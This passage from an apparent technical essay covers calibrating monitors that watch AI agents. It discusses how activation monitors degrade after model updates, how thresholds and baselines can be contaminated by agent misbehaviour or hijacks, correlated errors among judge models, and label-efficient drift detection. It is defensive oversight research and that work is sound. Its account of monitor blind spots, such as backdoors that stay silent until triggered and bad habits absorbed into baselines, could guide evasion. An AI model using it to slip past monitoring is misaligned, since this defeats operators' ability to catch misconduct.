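Because agents can be rerun, an operator can give an old agent and a new one the same harmless tasks in an isolated copy of the company's systems, log every command and compare the flags. If the monitor flags the new agent more often, harder tasks cannot be the reason. Amsterdam had no such test for its benefit applicants. Canale and Soulis also relied on being able to rerun agents to make their behavioural twins.

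Operators can also stage harmful tasks in isolation, thousands of times if necessary, whereas Google had fifteen volunteers to imitate insider attacks. Staged tests can still miss backdoors, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes as hidden behaviours in a model's weights that produce nothing unusual until a particular trigger appears. An agent told to misbehave may also do so differently from one that goes wrong by itself.

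New people usually join a workforce a few at a time, but a new release can replace every copy of an agent overnight. For this reason, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends revalidating safeguards whenever the underlying model changes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) advises operators to recalibrate thresholds and baselines on a regular schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and again after each model update.

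Unusual behavior can also be better evidence of harm in an agent than in a person. Copies of the same version should behave fairly similarly on similar work, so if one copy starts using tools the others never use, an attacker may have hijacked it. This is a good reason to compare an agent with other runs of the same version, but a much weaker reason to suspect it for working differently from another company's agent.

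A mistaken flag mainly burdens the people who use the agent. If a small firm relies on an agent unlike those the monitor was built on, its staff will have more interruptions and delays than staff elsewhere, even though the monitor never scores a person.

### When the monitored model is updated

Some monitors read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These monitors take little compute to run, but they depend on how one version of the model represents information. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained monitors for four subjects, including harmful requests and personal data, on two small open models, then updated the models without changing the monitors.

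Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money, seriously weakened the monitor in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. "Seriously" here means that the monitor's chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one fell by at least five percentage points. Monitors for personal data were affected most.

Duan repaired the monitors without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model, learning a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the original monitor to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a monitor only had to regain at least half of its lost performance to count as repaired.

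The repair needs two versions of one model with matching internal layers, so it would not help an operator who switches to another company's agent. Duan's monitors also read prompts instead of agents' actions. The test mainly measured how well they ranked examples, so an operator would still have to check the threshold.

### Why harmless examples cannot set the threshold

The normal curves used earlier show what that check requires. For the familiar agent, harmless actions have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 flags 0.135% of the harmless actions and half of the harmful ones.

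Suppose that the new agent's harmless actions have a mean score of 1. The old threshold of 3 flags 2.28% of them, and raising it to 4 brings the rate back to 0.135%. Whether the threshold should be raised depends on the scores of harmful actions, which could have shifted by the same amount, by more, or not at all.

| Mean score of the new agent's harmful actions | Caught at threshold 3 | Caught at threshold 4 |
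|---|---|---|
| 3 (no shift) | 50% | 16% |
| 4 (same shift as harmless actions) | 84% | 50% |
| 5 (larger shift) | 98% | 84% |

The harmless actions have the same scores in all three rows, so an operator can't determine which row applies from harmless data, however much they collect. In the middle row, raising the threshold makes both error rates the same for the two agents, but in the top row it makes the new agent's misconduct much harder to catch than the familiar agent's.

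The tradeoff also varies between rows. Among 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, the higher threshold avoids about 2,140 false alarms, but it misses about 34 more harmful actions in each of the first two rows and about 14 more in the last.

About 20 harmful actions would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 84%. But if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 20,000 randomly chosen actions to find that many. Staged tasks are a more practical source if they resemble the harm the operator is worried about.

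### A fresh baseline for each agent

An operator can adjust a monitor to a new agent without labelling data by recording the agent for a while and treating whatever it does as normal. This needs only enough logs, and it should stop the monitor from flagging the agent's harmless habits. The danger is contamination, since the recording may already include misbehaviour.

In the example, suppose the operator sets a new threshold three standard deviations above the new agent's average score, and harmful actions score 4 on average. If none of the recorded actions are harmful, the threshold is 4 and catches half of the harmful actions. Harmful actions in the recorded data raise both the average and the spread, which raises the threshold. If they make up 1% of the data, the threshold is about 4.16 and catches 44% of harmful actions. If they make up 10%, it is about 5.34 and catches only 9%.

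Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment plant built for research. They contaminated the supposedly normal training data with attacks equal to 1% to 10% of that data. Performance fell most for Local Outlier Factor and similar detectors, while Isolation Forest was fairly stable. A detector's performance with clean data did not predict how well it would withstand contamination.

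*Cyber Anomaly Detection Using Graph-node Role-dynamics* (2018) offers some reassurance about attacks that occur while a network monitor is being trained. A rarely active intruder may not appear in the training period, and an attack that escalates will involve methods that are not in the baseline. Neither point helps much with an AI agent that has a bad habit, because every copy may repeat the habit from the first day. It would then appear throughout the baseline and might never escalate.

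Repeated updates carry a similar risk. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that statistical baselines can lose sensitivity to unusual behaviour that persists, because the behaviour gradually becomes part of the baseline. An operator can reduce this risk by comparing each new baseline with the original and having people inspect a sample of the recording before accepting it as normal.

### Separate thresholds

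Giving each agent its own threshold changes the score at which that agent is flagged without changing the monitor. Choosing these thresholds well requires harmless and harmful cases from every agent. Reweighting, which Amsterdam tried, also depends on reliable labels for each group.

An easier method is to choose the threshold that flags the same share of the new agent's runs as of the old agent's. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled runs from a field of work absent from the detectors' training data. The false positive rate of the detector that counts tools fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. But the new threshold made the detector that uses the order of tools miss many more hijacks. It caught only 12–27% of them in a version of the test where 2% of runs were hijacked.

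Matching the flag rates keeps the number of alerts manageable but cannot improve a detector's ranking. It also assumes that the two agents misbehave equally often, an assumption that also weakened FairOD's fairness terms. If the new agent misbehaves more often, the operator will raise the threshold until its misconduct produces no extra alerts.

Small errors in setting a threshold can matter too. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulates 17 agents, each with its own limit on how far its behaviour may drift. A faulty calibration set one agent's limit at 0.126 instead of about 0.052, so the monitor gave only a mild warning when that agent had drifted well past the correct limit.

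A more lenient threshold for one agent also gives attackers a reason to impersonate it, so separate thresholds need the identity checks described earlier.

### Judging actions against written permissions

A monitor can instead compare an agent's actions with what somebody has asked or allowed it to do. An odd way of working should then matter less, as long as the agent stays within those limits.

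AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues compared it with their trained detectors on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs that none of the detectors had trained on. AlignmentCheck ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one 93% of the time, while the trained detectors did so between 47% and 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

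AlignmentCheck ranked well, but its error rates were not stable. The next table shows its results with two language models on AgentDojo and on AgentDrift, the synthetic collection used to train the other detectors. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the miss rate.

| Model running AlignmentCheck | AgentDojo | AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17%, 10% | 22%, 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4%, 12% | 31%, 13% |

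Claude raised far fewer false alarms than Llama on AgentDojo but more on AgentDrift. Some of the difference between the collections arises because about a quarter of AgentDrift's harmless runs were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. Still, an operator who tested only on AgentDojo would badly underestimate Claude's false alarms on AgentDrift. If 2% of runs were hijacked, about 68% of Claude's flags would be false on AgentDojo and 95% on AgentDrift.

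A user's request doesn't cover everything an agent may do. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) therefore add a profile of the agent's purpose, tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. They extract it from company policy, the agent's role and its developer's settings, in that order of authority. Under such a profile, a security agent may analyse a malicious prompt that would be out of place in a travel agent's work.

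On more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, the monitor ranked a harmful run above a harmless one 95% of the time when it had the agent's profile, 90% when it had the agent's raw settings instead, and 84% when it had neither. AlignmentCheck scored 91%. Having information about the agent seems to help, and organising it into a profile seems to help further.

This remedy needs policies that are accurate and reasonably complete. Copty and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the documents, but they acknowledge that the documents may have gaps or contradict one another. The monitor could still flag a harmless action that the policies omit, just as Claude Code's classifier may block a company's own storage until somebody lists it. If permissions are too broad, the monitor may miss a harmful action that falls within them.

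### Several monitors with different training

Combining monitors would help most if they made different mistakes. One monitor might flag an agent's style as suspicious while others, trained on different material, would not. In practice, language models share many of their errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Each judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

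effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions.

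*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Better models may make the problem worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies.

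None of these three studies tested monitors of AI agents. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested monitors on code with hidden backdoors and found that the monitors' skill mattered more than whether they came from different model families.

An operator who uses several monitors needs labelled cases to find out how often they are wrong together. Without those cases, the main risk is that the operator will be overconfident when the monitors agree. If every monitor learned from similar text, all of them may flag the same harmless but unfamiliar agent, and their agreement would look like strong evidence against it. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against correct answers separately for each model it judges, which also requires labelled cases from the new agent.

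### Human review with help from a model

People can supply those labels by reviewing a random sample of actions, including some the monitor did not flag. This takes time, and reviewers can be wrong or apply their own norms, as they did when labeling hate speech. A language model can label many more cases with little human effort, but its mistakes would bias the result.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. Their method uses human labels to estimate how far the labelling model is off, then corrects for it. In its simplest form,

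estimated error rate = model's estimate on the large sample + (people's estimate − model's estimate on the small sample)

Suppose a labelling model labels 12% of 1,000 monitor verdicts as wrong. On 50 other verdicts, people label 8% as wrong and the model labels 14% as wrong. The model overstates the error rate by 6 points on those 50, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 8 − 14 = 6%. The full method also adjusts the weight it gives the model's labels, based on how well they have predicted people's labels so far.

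The method repeats this at every step and keeps a running average of the error rate since monitoring began. Because the estimate is uncertain, it calculates a lower bound on the running average and an upper bound on the error rate from an earlier period when the system worked well. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the operator chose.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the true running average never rises above the original rate plus the tolerance, the chance that the method ever raises a false alarm stays below a level the operator sets. This holds however long monitoring lasts and however bad the labelling model is, though a bad model delays detection. There is no corresponding guarantee that the method will catch a real deterioration, or catch it quickly.

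The proof requires correct human labels for at least one case at every step, and both samples must be drawn at random from current activity. The guarantee would not hold if people labelled only the cases the monitor flagged. The method does not raise an alarm for harmless changes, unlike the one in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which can do so when a model's confidence becomes more accurate.

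In most of the experiments, each step had one correct label and 15 cases without one, and the limit on false alarms was 25%. The next table gives the approximate step at which each method raised an alarm.

| Task | Error rate passed the limit | Correct labels only | Correct labels and model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Answering questions that became harder | 280 | 530 | 500 |

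The model labels helped modestly. On the questions, they cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220, but the operator would still have needed about 500 correct labels by the time of the alarm. A better labelling model shortened the wait, from about 509 steps with the weakest model to 450 with GPT-4.1. On the images, a method that used no correct labels after deployment never raised an alarm.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on monitors of AI agents, where its running average could be slow to reflect a change. If a monitor's error rate was 2% for 1,000 steps and jumped to 10% when a new agent arrived, the average would take another 600 steps to reach 5%. An operator could avoid this delay by restarting the calculation with each release and keeping the old error rate for comparison, though each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

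Harmful actions are also rare. If 1% of actions are harmful and the miss rate rises from 16% to 50%, the monitor's overall error rate rises by only about a third of a percentage point. Few operators could afford enough labels to detect so small a change. The method is therefore better suited to noticing a surge in false alarms than a collapse in detection, which an operator would have to look for with staged harmful tasks.
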